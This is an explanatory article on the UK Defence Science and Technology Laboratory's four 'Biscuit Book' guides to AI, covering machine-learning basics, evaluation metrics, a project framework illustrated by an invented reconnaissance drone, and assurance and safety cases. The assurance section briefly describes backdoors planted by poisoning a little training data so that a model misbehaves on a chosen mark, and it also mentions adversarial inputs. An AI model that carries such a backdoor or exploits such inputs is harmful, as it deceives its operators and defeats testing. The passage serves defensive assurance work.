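# Dstl's Biscuit Books on artificial intelligence and autonomy

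## What the Biscuit Books are, and the first one on machine learning (2019)

The Biscuit Books are short, free guides to technical subjects, published by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that carries out and commissions defence research. They are for people who deal with a technology at work but aren't specialists in it. Dstl describes them as simple guides to dip into over a cup of tea and a biscuit, hence the name. Four of them cover artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy. AI is roughly the set of techniques that let computers do tasks for which people need intelligence, and autonomy is a system's use of AI to determine its own course of action.

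The government established Dstl in 2001, after part-privatising the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. By its twenty-fifth anniversary, the laboratory employed around 4,800 people, according to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. Most were scientists, engineers and analysts, working in fields from chemical defence and explosives forensics to lasers and quantum technology. In May 2018, the Defence Secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced the AI Lab at Dstl's site in Porton Down, Wiltshire. The Ministry of Defence, in *Flagship AI Lab announced* (2018), called it a single flagship for AI, data science and machine learning (methods by which a computer system learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer). Dstl was already delivering more than £20 million of AI-related research, including work on autonomous vehicles and decision aids for commanders. The AI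 Lab produced the first Biscuit Book fourteen months after the announcement.

Dstl has a practical reason to teach the basics, because a customer with a wrong idea of AI is likely to commission the wrong thing. It works mainly for MOD but also for more than 40 other government departments and agencies. *AI and data science*, Dstl's overview of its work in the field, lists "de-mystify" as one of the laboratory's missions and mentions help for government customers who commission its services. In a podcast from about 2022, Wavell Room's *A Soldier, a Sailor and a Scientist*, one of the hosts remarked that for five years every senior officer had sprinkled AI into every speech like pixie dust. The guest, Steven Meers, who led Dstl's contribution to the new Defence AI Centre, said he spent a lot of his time managing the hype.

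Dstl describes the readers of the series as "the people we work with, in MOD and beyond", without specifying rank or trade. The first guide assumes a reader who has used Alexa and Netflix, can follow a fraction, and may soon have to judge a supplier's offer. It also invites readers to do business with Dstl, and closes with the AI Lab's email address. For a piece of outreach, however, it is unusually willing to discourage readers. It suggests that machine learning may not be the best approach for someone with little data, and advises against buying the system in its own worked example.

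The series began with Dstl's *AI, data science and machine learning* (23 July 2019), the primer that the rest of this section discusses. *Building Blocks for AI and Autonomy* (23 October 2020) gives a framework for thinking through an AI project, and *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (12 October 2021) is about how to judge whether such systems deserve trust. The fourth is *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (26 July 2023). Dstl appears to have published no fifth AI title by December 2026, though it has used the format for other subjects, such as quantum physics in *It Takes Two to Entangle* (2022).

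### Sorting out the words

*The Dstl Biscuit Book* (2019) is a primer meant to explain the common terminology and help the reader separate fact from fiction. Mercedes Torres Torres of the University of Nottingham wrote it with Glen Hart and Toni Emery of Dstl, drawing on her *AI Micropedia* (2019). Dstl revised the book in 2020 and reissued it as web pages, *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning* (2025).

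They begin by defining three terms. AI is the body of theories and techniques that allow computer systems to perform tasks that normally require human or biological intelligence. Data science combines statistics, mathematics, computer science and subject knowledge to extract insight from data. Machine learning aims to give computer systems the ability to learn and improve without explicit programming. AI and data science are defined by their purposes, and machine learning is a means of serving either, so a customer who asks for AI may receive machine learning.

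The primer acknowledges that the first two definitions are not settled, and Dstl's own people do not fully agree on them. The primer counts rule-based programs as AI. Meers would not, because he considers a system intelligent only if it learns, and a factory robot following fixed rules merely automated. A supplier could therefore call a rule-based product AI under the primer's definition but not under Meers's.

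To show how loosely people use the label, Torres Torres and colleagues cite a recent study of over 2,800 European start-ups claiming to use AI, and write that only 40% actually did. They do not name the study, but it is almost certainly *The State of AI 2019* (2019), for which the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 purported AI start-ups in 13 countries. The primer has the result backwards. MMC found evidence of AI that was material to what the company offered in approximately 60% of cases (1,580 companies, or strictly 56%), and the 40% was the remainder. The mistake is easy to make, because the announcement carried by Cambridge Network, *New research identifies ‘the age of the AI entrepreneur’*, reported that 40% of "AI" companies showed little evidence of AI.

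The word "claiming" is also doubtful. The Quint, relaying a report in Forbes, noted that third-party analysts' sites had often applied the AI label, rather than the companies themselves. A business may also use AI even if there is no evidence that AI is material to it. The correct figure still gives reasonable support to the primer's advice to be wary of the word "AI". But a reader who believed the printed figure would think that a typical "AI start-up" probably used no AI, when MMC's count suggests that it probably did.

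The book also distinguishes between narrow and general intelligence. Narrow AI performs one main task, and the authors put every system then in existence in this category, including Amazon's Alexa, which had a limited set of operations and only gave the illusion of understanding. A machine with general intelligence could perform many tasks, be aware of what it was doing, and learn and adapt by itself. The authors give HAL, R2-D2 and Data from *Star Trek* as examples, and note that all three are from science fiction. About three years later, Meers said that two categories were too few. He added "broad AI" between them, for systems that can apply what they have learned in one area to another, and said that the first examples were beginning to appear.

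### How a machine learns

The primer's best explanation compares two robot mice in a maze. The first has a programmer's rules for exploring the maze until it finds a reward. It does quite well until it meets something the programmer did not think of, such as a new type of obstacle, and then it gets stuck. The second starts without these rules and is completely lost for many runs, but after enough of them it works out its own, although not in a form a person would recognise as rules.

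The first mouse stands for symbolic AI, which dominated the field until the late 1990s. Symbolic programs reason from explicit statements, such as "if A is within B, and B is within C, then A is within C". Few everyday ideas can be defined so precisely. Most people picture a bird as something small and feathered that flies and tweets, and they easily accept that some birds do not fly or tweet, but a rule-based program has great difficulty with such exceptions. Symbolic AI is still useful, for instance for giving a machine a formal description of how an army divides into divisions, brigades and battalions.

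The kinds of machine learning differ in what the machine learns from. In supervised learning, people first label the examples, marking thousands of pictures "cat" or "not cat", and the machine finds a function that links each picture to its label. This gives the most accurate results, according to Torres Torres and colleagues, but labelling can be slow and may need experts. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and looks for groups of similar items in the data. In reinforcement learning, the second mouse's method, a program receives a reward for each decision and tries to maximise the total. This works well in games, where the score provides the reward. The book also lists semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, but does not explain it.

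Most of the progress has come from artificial neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units, called "neurons", with a weighted connection from each unit to units in the next layer. To train a network to recognise moods, someone shows it many happy, sad and neutral faces, and each face shifts the weights a little, until a new happy face produces the output "happy". Deep learning uses many such layers. In a system for recognising vehicles, the first layers may respond to lines, later ones to circles and rectangles, and the last to types of vehicle. Training produces a large set of numbers, and the primer's main warning is based on this fact.

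Before any of this can happen, somebody has to prepare the data. The book warns that working with data is hard, and that readers who find it easy are either lucky or mistaken. One dataset may refer to the same company as "IBM", "I.B.M." and "International Business Machines", and another may define "vehicle" differently from the user. The book repeats the common claim, which it notes is never attributed, that this cleaning and merging takes up 80% of a project. Meers has since said that 80% of every one of his own AI projects had been about the data.

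Developers then split the prepared data into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to check and adjust the training, and in particular to catch over-fitting, in which a model becomes too sensitive to peculiarities of its training examples. They use the test set, which is new to the model, for the final assessment. No item may appear in more than one set, because the model could then score well on examples already used to develop it.

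The primer illustrates over-fitting with a model that is supposed to pick out images containing tanks but may become sensitive to green things in general. Torres Torres and colleagues say that the validation set can help to correct for this, but they don't mention that it must not share the training set's bias. If every tank in the collection stood in a green field and every picture without a tank showed a car park, randomly dividing the pictures into training, validation and test sets would give all three the same flaw. A model that had learned "green" would do well on all of them, then fail on a tank in a desert. Keeping the sets separate guards against a model that has memorised its examples, but not against examples that are all misleading in the same way. Correcting that requires collecting pictures of tanks on sand and of fields without tanks. The primer gives part of this remedy elsewhere,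 when it advises readers to find out how a dataset came about and how that may have biased it.

### Measuring success

The primer illustrates how to judge a model's results with the example of a machine that sorts people into male and female, perhaps from photographs, to find the males. The machine correctly labels seven males as male (true positives), but it labels five females as male (false positives) and four males as female (false negatives).

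Precision is the share of the machine's selections that are right:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 7/12 = 0.583

Recall is the share of the things sought that the machine found:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 7/11 = 0.636

F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 0.609

All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The authors calculate the first two, call the results not terribly good, and say they would not advise buying this solution.

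They also define accuracy, the share of all cases that the machine gets right, but cannot calculate it here because the example has no figure for females correctly labelled as female (true negatives). An invented figure shows why accuracy needs careful handling. Let there be 84 of them, so that the machine has judged 100 people:

| | Actually male | Actually female |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled male | 7 | 5 |
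| Labelled female | 4 | 84 (invented) |

Accuracy is now (7 + 84)/100, or 0.91, but the machine still misses four of the eleven males. A machine that labelled everybody female would score 0.89 while finding no males. When the things being sought are rare, as military targets in satellite images usually are, the many easy negatives inflate accuracy in this way. F1 is harder to inflate because it excludes true negatives and stays low if either precision or recall is low. A machine that labelled all 100 people male would have perfect recall, but a precision of 0.11 and an F1 of only 0.20.

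Which error matters more depends on the job. Meers described Spotter, a Dstl system that extracts objects from satellite imagery so that analysts can quickly find the images a person needs to examine. Low precision in such a system wastes analysts' time, but low recall is worse because they may never look at an important image.

Unfortunately, the primer muddles this point. Recall penalises false negatives, but Torres Torres and colleagues write that it is more restrictive than precision because it penalises false positives, which do not appear in their own formula for recall. If the machine mislabelled another 50 females as male, recall would stay at 7/11 while precision would fall to 7/62, or 0.11. The mistake remains in the revised edition and could mislead the buyers the guide is meant for. A buyer worried about false alarms who relied on the sentence rather than the formula would ask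 for high recall, which a supplier can deliver by having the machine raise the alarm at everything.

### What can go wrong

The 2019 Biscuit Book gives the limits of AI as much weight as its strengths. It cautions that reports of AI diagnosing illness or preventing crime usually describe success in very specific circumstances. It then identifies two deeper problems.

One is dependence on data. A model can learn only from its examples, which people have usually gathered and labelled. The primer describes an unnamed company that built a system in 2014 to filter job applicants' CVs, partly to remove bias from hiring. The system learned from ten years of the company's own records. Hiring in those years had been biased, so the system reproduced that bias. Although nobody had written a rule against women, it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and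 rejected graduates of two all-women's colleges.

Meers accepts that bias is almost impossible to remove from data but draws a less gloomy conclusion. Human recruiters are biased too, and nobody can put a percentage on their bias, whereas one can count how often a machine errs for each group of people: "If I can measure it, I can fix it." The part about measurement is persuasive. With the CV filter, one could compute recall separately for good male and good female candidates and compare the two. But this requires knowing which candidates were good, and if that knowledge comes from the same ten years of biased decisions, the comparison will be biased too.

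The book gives a page, headed "The Big Problem with ML", to the other problem, which is that "nobody knows what it's doing". Engineers understand the general principles of neural networks, but they cannot look at a trained network and say in any detail why it gives the answers it does. This makes its answers hard to interpret and its faults hard to repair. That hardly matters to somebody scanning the web for pictures of kittens, but for machine learning that controls an aircraft, the book insists, "we really do need to understand what is going on". The first robot mouse gets stuck more often than the second, but its programmer can read the rules and see why. Research on "explainable AI" aims to give learned systems similar transparency, though in 2019 the book judged it still far from a solution. At best it could show which pixels had led a machine to call a picture of a dog a dog, and the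 choice of pixels tended to look weird and explain little.

Passing many tests may not be enough to justify trust in an aircraft's software, even though doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it had a good record, before anyone knew how it worked. Test results are evidence only about conditions like those tested. The tank classifier could have an excellent record on green fields, but that record would not show whether it worked in the desert. Without some understanding of what a model has learned, it is hard to tell which new conditions are like the old ones in the ways that matter.

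## Building Blocks for AI and Autonomy (2020)

The 2019 primer is mostly about how a model learns and how to measure its mistakes. Dstl's second guide, *Building Blocks for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020), covers everything else that an AI project needs. It says that people who see an impressive demonstration assume the technology will quickly bring value in their own field, and are usually disappointed because they have looked at the technology in isolation. A model that finds vehicles in pictures is useless to a patrol that cannot get the results over its radio, has no permission to collect the pictures, or does not believe the answers. The guide sets out a framework of nine "building blocks" for every project to consider, with a list of questions under each.

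Data scientists at the AI Lab wrote the guide for Dstl's customers, drawing on the experience of teams running MOD-funded AI research. Dstl describes it as advice, not departmental or government policy, so nobody in defence has to follow it. The teams were well placed to see projects go wrong, but Dstl names no failed project and gives no figures, so a reader can't tell whether, for example, bad data causes more projects to fail than bad contracts do.

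### From talks to a guide

Dstl presented the framework almost a year before publication. *Constructing the Future* (2019), the University of Oxford's listing for a talk on 7 November that year, describes the building blocks as a framework still in development, with three Dstl projects as case studies.

Meers, then head of the AI Lab, gave a fuller account at a web science conference in July 2020. His slides, *Challenges around socio-technical AI Systems in Defence* (Meers, 2020), described an "AI paradox" in which it is deceptively easy to launch a pilot with powerful early results but "fiendishly hard" to deliver the same thing across a large enterprise. He called his approach socio-technical because it treats people and organisations as part of the system along with the software. He reported that five groups were already using the blocks: scientists and engineers, research planners, policy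 makers, programme managers and military desk officers. On the same slide, he requested "external validation of this approach". The guide came out less than four months later and does not mention any such validation. Use by five groups suggests that people found the framework convenient, but it does not show that the framework improved their projects.

Meers also had concrete examples, which the published guide lacks. One was software aboard HMS *Defender*, a Type 45 destroyer, that reads over 4,500 sensors, forecasts their values and flags anomalies. An anomaly may mean a worn component or just a broken sensor, so someone has to investigate. Working through a case like that would have shown readers how the blocks fit together.

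### What counts as autonomous

Dstl keeps the primer's definition of AI and also defines autonomy and autonomous systems. A system has autonomy if it uses AI "to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions", and an autonomous system is one with AI-based components that let it do so. Dstl's examples are a self-driving car that decides when to accelerate and brake, and a spam filter that decides which emails to block.

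The car easily fits Dstl's definition of autonomy, since it makes a long series of decisions and each affects the next. The spam filter fits less easily because it makes only one decision per email, between two options, which seems too little to call a "course of action". If it qualifies, so does almost any classifier whose output triggers something. A filter that used the same model but only marked suspicious emails, leaving the user to delete them, would arguably not qualify. Autonomy in Dstl's sense therefore depends on what the rest of the system does with the model's output, which suits a guide about whole systems. Dstl concedes that the line is not strict.

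The definition also depends on the disputed meaning of "AI". For example, a filter that blocks every email containing the word "lottery" would be autonomous under the primer's definition of AI but only automated under Meers's. NATO's definitions, which Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compare with those of individual states in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, would also class the filter as automated. They define an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and an autonomous system as one that decides how to reach its goals and may be unpredictable.

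Official British doctrine once set a much higher bar for autonomy than Dstl does. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, an autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which would exclude the spam filter and probably the car. Taddeo and Blanchard called this threshold unusually high and argued that a promise not to build weapons that met it would leave out the ones states were actually developing. The ministry has since withdrawn that doctrine. Its binding rules on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), require only that the system can act on high-level goals from human operators and choose among courses of action without depending on their oversight. Dstl's threshold is lower still. It would be a poor basis for a treaty, but it does no harm in a checklist, because even a spam filter needs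 data, permission and somebody to maintain it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) replaces the yes-or-no question with a spectrum of five levels:

| Level | What the system does | A car at that level (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Human operated | Nothing independently | The driver does everything |
| Operator assistance | Helps the operator | It warns that it is drifting out of its lane |
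| Task autonomy | Carries out a pre-set task once the operator starts it | It parks when the driver presses a button |
| Conditional autonomy | Carries out an action that the operator selects, under supervision and in specified conditions | It drives on a motorway while the driver watches |
| Highly autonomous | Makes its own decisions within goals that people set | It takes a passenger to an address by a route of its own choosing |

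The same car could operate at several of these levels in one journey. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from Parliament's science office, notes that military systems may also have different modes for different circumstances. The spam filter belongs roughly under task autonomy, one level below the car on the motorway. A higher level does not always mean less supervision, since a driver watches the car but nobody watches the filter.

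The filter can run unsupervised because its mistakes do little harm. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, explains why one scale cannot capture this. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on at least three things: the relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision people delegate, and the system's maturity and reliability. In a note to its spectrum, the Ministry of Defence says that the right level of human oversight varies with the design, the mission and the context. A buyer who has placed a system on the spectrum therefore still has to work out how much control it needs.

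### The nine blocks

The blocks vary in size and importance from project to project, so Dstl compares them to Lego rather than breeze blocks. It sorts the blocks into three groups.

The "core elements" are data, algorithms, platform and integration, which together make up the AI and let it exhibit autonomy. For data, Dstl asks whether they exist in a usable format (the answer is often "no" or "yes, but …"), whether anyone still understands them, and whether the project can legally and practically access them. A team without data can collect some, generate synthetic data or give up, and Dstl accepts that giving up may be right if collection is very hard or costly. For algorithms, Dstl asks whether the team understands how its algorithm works, but admits that this is close to a trick question for machine learning, where the realistic aim is to know in which situations the algorithm is likely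 to work. Dstl also says teams should check that the licence on other people's code permits their use.

The **platform** is the hardware and software on which a team develops the AI and later runs it. Development and use usually happen on different machines, and Dstl suspects that many teams think too late about how to move the AI from one to the other. It also asks what happens if the wifi goes down. **Integration** means fitting the system in with other systems and with people. Dstl warns against assuming that a machine can replace an operator and leave everything else unchanged. The people who work with the machine need a valued role, and should not have to spend much of their time correcting its actions.

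The system will fail without three "critical factors" that are not parts of it: advantage, consent and confidence. Advantage is the reason for the project. Questions about it include whether partial success would still be worth having, whether a saving in one department imposes a cost on another, and whether users are on the team and listened to or only attended the kick-off meeting. Consent includes the question "Fundamentally, should we pursue this capability?" and also covers law, policy, ethics, appetite for risk, and the willingness of suppliers and partners to take part.

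**Confidence** means having grounds to trust the system and being able to satisfy others that it can be trusted. The user, the commander acting on its output, the regulator and the public will each need something different. Dstl asks whether the system will fail gracefully in situations it wasn't designed for and what level of assurance a project requires, but leaves evidence-gathering to its next guide.

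The last two blocks are "cross-cutting enablers", which support the other seven. **Enterprise** is the wider organisation with its partners and suppliers. Together they must buy the system, govern it, train its users and update it when the vehicle or aircraft that carries it changes. **Expertise** means having the right skills for every block, from inside or outside the organisation, and a team with varied backgrounds and ways of thinking.

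### One project through all nine

The connections between blocks are easier to see in a single project. Suppose the army wants a small battery-powered drone that flies ahead of a patrol, picks out vehicles and reports them to a soldier's tablet. The project and all its numbers are invented.

It makes sense to start with advantage, though Dstl numbers it fifth, because what the patrol wants to know determines much of the work under data. If it only wants to know that something is on the road, one label, "vehicle", will do. If it wants to know what kind of vehicle, the team needs many more pictures, and labellers who can tell a troop carrier from a lorry from above. The pictures must also match the conditions of use. Those from a summer exercise may be of little use in snow, and enemy crews may cover their vehicles with netting once they learn about the drone. Synthetic pictures could help,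 but only if the team knows what a netted vehicle looks like from the air.

The platform also limits the size of the model. If the drone's camera takes ten 2-megabyte pictures a second, it produces 160 megabits per second, but the radio can carry only 5. The drone cannot send everything to a large computer at base, so the model must run on board. POST notes that onboard hardware takes up space and needs power, which can reduce the range of a battery-powered system. A heavier processor would therefore permit a larger model but shorten the flight.

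Suppose the processor the drone can carry takes 0.4 seconds to run the team's most accurate neural network on one picture. It can then process only 2.5 pictures a second, or one in every four the camera takes. A smaller network that takes 0.1 seconds can keep up with the camera but misses more of the vehicles in each picture. The platform has limited the size of the algorithm, and the better choice depends on the terrain. On an open road, where a vehicle is in view for ten seconds, the large network can process 25 pictures of it. If the vehicle crosses a gap between trees in 0.3 seconds, the large network may not process any pictures of it, while the small one processes about three.

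The need for confidence also limits the choice of algorithm. If the commander must know why the drone reported a vehicle, a neural network is awkward to use. A simpler model that works from a few measured features, such as length and heat, could show which of them led to the report, but might do worse under trees. Dstl says more generally that a project with a real need for explanations should choose its type of algorithm accordingly. An easier option is to send a small cropped picture with every report and let the soldier judge. Five crops a second at 50 kilobytes each need only 2 megabits per second, which the radio can carry.

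This creates a problem under integration, because the soldier now sees only what the model has selected. She can dismiss its false alarms but cannot notice the vehicles it missed. The remaining 3 megabits per second could carry one whole picture every five or six seconds, as a sample to check for missed vehicles. But searching mostly empty pictures is dull, and a soldier on patrol has to pay attention to other things. An analyst could search them after the flight if the drone stores its pictures. The transmissions also create a problem under advantage because, as POST notes, an adversary can detect radio signals and so discover a covert operation.

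The drone carries no weapon, but consent is still complicated. According to POST, unarmed tools that help to identify targets raise many of the same ethical issues as armed ones. If the patrol may call in artillery based on a report, lawyers and commanders will want to know how often the drone mistakes a civilian van for a military vehicle. A team that used only the label "vehicle" cannot tell them and has to relabel its pictures.

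An enterprise problem could arise a year later if the army fits a new camera, because a model trained on the old camera's pictures may then do worse. Somebody must have the job of retesting the model, and they need a contract that gives the army access to the training data. Expertise affects whether anyone sees these problems in time. A team of data scientists would probably have noticed the trade-off between speed and accuracy, but it might have needed a lawyer to ask about the vans and an infantry soldier to point out that nobody on patrol has time to watch a tablet.

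### Risk as a list of questions

Dstl presents risk largely as something people fail to think about early enough. It uses the acronym OSINTOT, "Oh sugar, I never thought of that", for what somebody says after an expensive aircraft is wrecked. The argument about timing is sound, because asking about civilian vans takes the drone team almost no work before it labels its pictures and a great deal afterwards.

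Dstl tells readers to assume that all data are biased in some way and to find out which biases matter. It asks whether old training data will still represent the world when the system is in use, and how a team will maintain the performance of a system that keeps learning. Every block needs protection against attack. Dstl also asks which behaviours the system must not have, such as harming people. This is worth asking separately because a system with a good average score can still, on rare occasions, cause a disaster.

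The best of these questions is "Will the user get bored?" If the machine does most of the work and leaves only the tedious parts, the operator may lose concentration and the whole system may perform worse. Meers had made a similar point about sensors, that people cannot effectively monitor large numbers of them for long. Human supervision may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears in a diagram of the system.

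That makes it harder to keep a person in control. Dstl asks how the user will maintain meaningful control "where necessary", but does not explain where it is necessary. The Ministry of Defence dropped that qualification in its 2024 rules, which always require enough human involvement, of a kind that suits the context, to achieve meaningful control. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's plans.

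On ethics, Dstl asks readers to consider the case against building a system and the case against not building it. This is reasonable because without a drone, a soldier may have to walk ahead and look. Some other questions under consent favour going ahead. If a project cannot operate within the law or policy, Dstl asks whether it is possible to influence them and what the risks of not developing the capability would be. A ministry may properly seek to change a rule, but "give up" appears as an explicit option only under data, where the reasons are difficulty and cost.

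The list of questions is useful because an officer with no mathematics can put them to a supplier, and few specialists would think of them all. But Dstl sets no thresholds. It asks whether data are "sufficiently representative" without suggesting how to decide what is sufficient. It also doesn't rank the questions, so the similarity of one interface to another gets a single bullet point, the same as whether to build the system at all. And no answer, however bad, requires a project to stop. If one team found that its drone misses 5% of vehicles and another found that its drone misses 40%, both could truthfully report that they had considered confidence.

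Dstl replies that the blocks set out what to consider, not how to do it. For guidance on how, it refers readers to experts and "supporting materials". Meers had told his audience that best practice guides with detailed advice underpinned the framework, but the published guide does not name them.

The reply fairly answers anyone who wanted a manual. It also partly excuses the lack of numbers, because an error rate that is tolerable for a spam filter could be intolerable for the drone. Even the Ministry of Defence's binding rules contain no general scale of dependability, though they require each use of AI to have a risk rating, which determines who must approve it. Critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If severe harms are occurring, the project must halt until those responsible can manage the risk.

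Dstl could have included something similar, without telling anyone how to build a system, by adding the question "What answer would make us stop?" to each block. The drone team might then write down, before its trials, that no patrol will use the drone if it labels more than one in a hundred civilian vans as military. The right figure is debatable, but it is better to debate it before the team has spent its budget and grown attached to the drone.

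## The guides to assurance (2021) and intelligence analysis (2023)

A limit such as "no more than one civilian van in a hundred labelled as military" is useful only if someone can show whether the drone meets it. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) covers gathering such evidence and organising it so that a decision-maker can judge how far to trust a system. Dstl calls this assurance and stresses that it does not guarantee safety. Without enough assurance, people may use a system while it is still dangerous, or wait so long that they lose the benefit.

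### Why autonomy is hard to vouch for

Testers can check an automated system by working through the situations its rules cover. According to Dstl, the central difficulty in assuring an autonomous system is that people value it for responding to situations nobody anticipated, and nobody can write tests for those situations in advance.

Dstl describes autonomous systems as sometimes unpredictable, but later as much more predictable than humans, and both can be true. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same picture at any hour, whereas a tired soldier may not. But its designers may have no idea how it will respond to a kind of picture it wasn't trained on.

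The usual way to organise the evidence is an assurance case, or safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the drone, the main claim might be that a patrol can safely rely on it in daylight on open roads. Smaller claims about the camera, the training pictures and the soldier's instructions would support it, each with its own evidence. Dstl also wants the case to include evidence against the system. Testers should try to make it go wrong, and if they find no problems, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

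Verification checks a system against its specification ("did we build the thing right?"), while validation checks it against the user's need ("did we build the right thing?"). Suppose the specification requires the drone to find 95% of vehicles on open roads in daylight. A drone that finds 97% passes verification, but it fails validation if the patrol mostly moves through woods at night. Readers of the 2019 primer may find the word "validation" confusing, because data scientists use a "validation set" to adjust a model during training. In the survey *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), Ashmore of Dstl and Calinescu and Paterson of the University of York warn that this differs from validation in software engineering, which is an independent assessment.

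An assurance case generally needs evidence about both the process and the product, because a careful team can still build a bad drone and trials cover only some conditions for a limited time. Process-based evidence concerns how the developers worked, including whether they followed their own procedures and, to a limited extent, the supplier's track record. Product-based evidence comes from testing and using the finished system.

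The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences, and on exposure to that risk, meaning how many systems are in use and for how long. A failure rate that hardly matters in a short trial could therefore be unacceptable across a fleet. For example, if a hypothetical machine fails on average once in 100,000 hours, five of them running for 20 hours each accumulate 100 hours and have an expected 0.001 failures. Five thousand running for 2,000 hours each accumulate 10 million hours and have an expected 100 failures.

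The same arithmetic limits what a trial can prove. If a machine fails at a constant average rate of once in *m* hours, its probability of running for *t* hours without failing is e^(−t/m). A much worse machine, failing once in 1,000 hours, would still have a 90% chance of passing the 100-hour trial without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than one in 100,000 hours, a team would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one machine running day and night. Trials alone therefore cannot justify widely deploying a system whose failures must be very rare.

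### From requirements to systems-of-systems

Dstl works upwards from requirements, through hardware, data, algorithms and integration, to whole systems and groups of systems. In ordinary engineering, a team divides a clear requirement into smaller, more precise ones until each is easy to test. This is much harder with machine learning. Nobody can write down exactly what a vehicle looks like from the air, for example, so the training pictures have to express part of the requirement. The team can still collect evidence, but it does not fit together as well.

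The computing **hardware** matters because the machine that runs a deployed model may store numbers less precisely than the one that trained it, and so produce different answers. It may also produce them too late, as in Dstl's example of a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after hitting a tree. Design details for mass-market hardware can be hard to get, so testers may have to treat it as a black box. They also have to retest whenever the data, algorithm or hardware changes.

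The data serve as part of the requirement, so a wrong label is in effect a wrong instruction. Dstl suggests having several people label the same pictures and checking for differences. It also warns that an attacker can create a backdoor by altering a small amount of training data. The model then misbehaves only in chosen circumstances, such as when a vehicle carries a certain mark, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

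For the **algorithm**, Dstl highlights the loss function, the formula that scores a model's mistakes during training. If it scores all mistakes alike, training does not specifically discourage the model from confusing a stop sign with a 50-mile-an-hour limit. An independent team should test the most critical algorithms with independent data.

**Integration** can make up for some of an algorithm's weaknesses. Engineers can run several algorithms and compare their outputs, as aircraft flight control systems do with conventional software. They can also add a simple monitor that replaces a failed output with a default, so that a vehicle can stop safely. Comparison helps less if all the algorithms learned from the same data, because they may make the same mistakes.

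For the whole **system**, the team has to decide what "safe" means where people will use it. A stationary car is safe in a parking space but not in the middle lane of a motorway. Safety also should not depend on a user reacting instantly in a confusing situation. In a **system-of-systems**, machines that work well alone can still cause trouble together, and it may be unclear which one to change. If every machine is designed to give way, two could wait for each other forever, and an adversary could stop either by standing in front of it. Dstl admits that it has no good answers to these problems.

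### Where to test, and when to stop

To help testers decide which inputs to try, Dstl borrows four "domains" from Ashmore and colleagues:

| Domain | Inputs it contains | Invented example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Everything the software can accept | A picture of random dots |
| Operational | What the algorithm would expect to receive in use | A lorry on a wet road |
| Failure | What it may receive if another part fails | A half-black picture from a broken camera |
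| Adversarial | What it may receive under deliberate attack | A lorry painted to look like a hedge to the model |

Nobody can test the whole input domain. Even a small greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256^65,536 possible versions, a number with more than 157,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless. Testers can use the other domains to focus on the inputs that matter, but they still have to choose among those inputs. Dstl advises spreading the tests evenly mathematically and also covering the inputs in a way that makes sense in context, for instance with similar numbers of pictures from each type of weather.

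The guide and the survey arrange the domains differently. Dstl puts the failure and adversarial domains inside the operational domain. Ashmore and colleagues define all three as parts of the input domain and separate system failures from environmental effects, so a cracked lens belongs to the failure domain and a fly on the lens to the operational domain. Under Dstl's arrangement, nobody can claim to have covered operational use without considering broken cameras and enemies. But it also makes a single average score more misleading, because good results on many ordinary pictures can hide failure on the few that come from attacks. It is safer to report a separate result for each domain.

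Even then, a team would not know when to stop, and Dstl acknowledges that "how much is enough?" has no answer yet. The unsolved problems that Ashmore and colleagues list include measuring coverage of the operational and adversarial domains and drawing samples from the failure domain. Conventional assurance relies on recognised good practice, which did not exist for AI in 2021, so teams had to argue each case separately.

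If a team cannot make a convincing case, Dstl suggests building safety controls from technology other than AI. This works when a simple rule can recognise the danger. For example, conventional software can stop a drone from leaving a permitted area, whatever its neural network outputs. But it cannot correct a drone that mistakes a civilian van for a troop carrier, because no simple rule can tell the two apart, which is why the drone needs a neural network.

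For more detail, Dstl recommends AMLAS, a method from York whose developers include two of the three people behind the four domains. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for part of the safety argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that a tester can measure: the box it draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

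AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk either. It covers only the machine-learning component and takes that level from outside, for instance from existing standards or the performance of an older system. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader approach that also covers general-purpose AI.

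The assurance guide relies mostly on established safety engineering and the survey by Ashmore and colleagues, the only technical study among its seven references. Two of the others are earlier Biscuit Books, and four deal with ethics or government policy. Dstl describes no system that it has assured in this way. This omission weakens the claim that its structured approach leads to informed decisions more than it weakens the definitions. A single worked case would have made that claim easier to judge.

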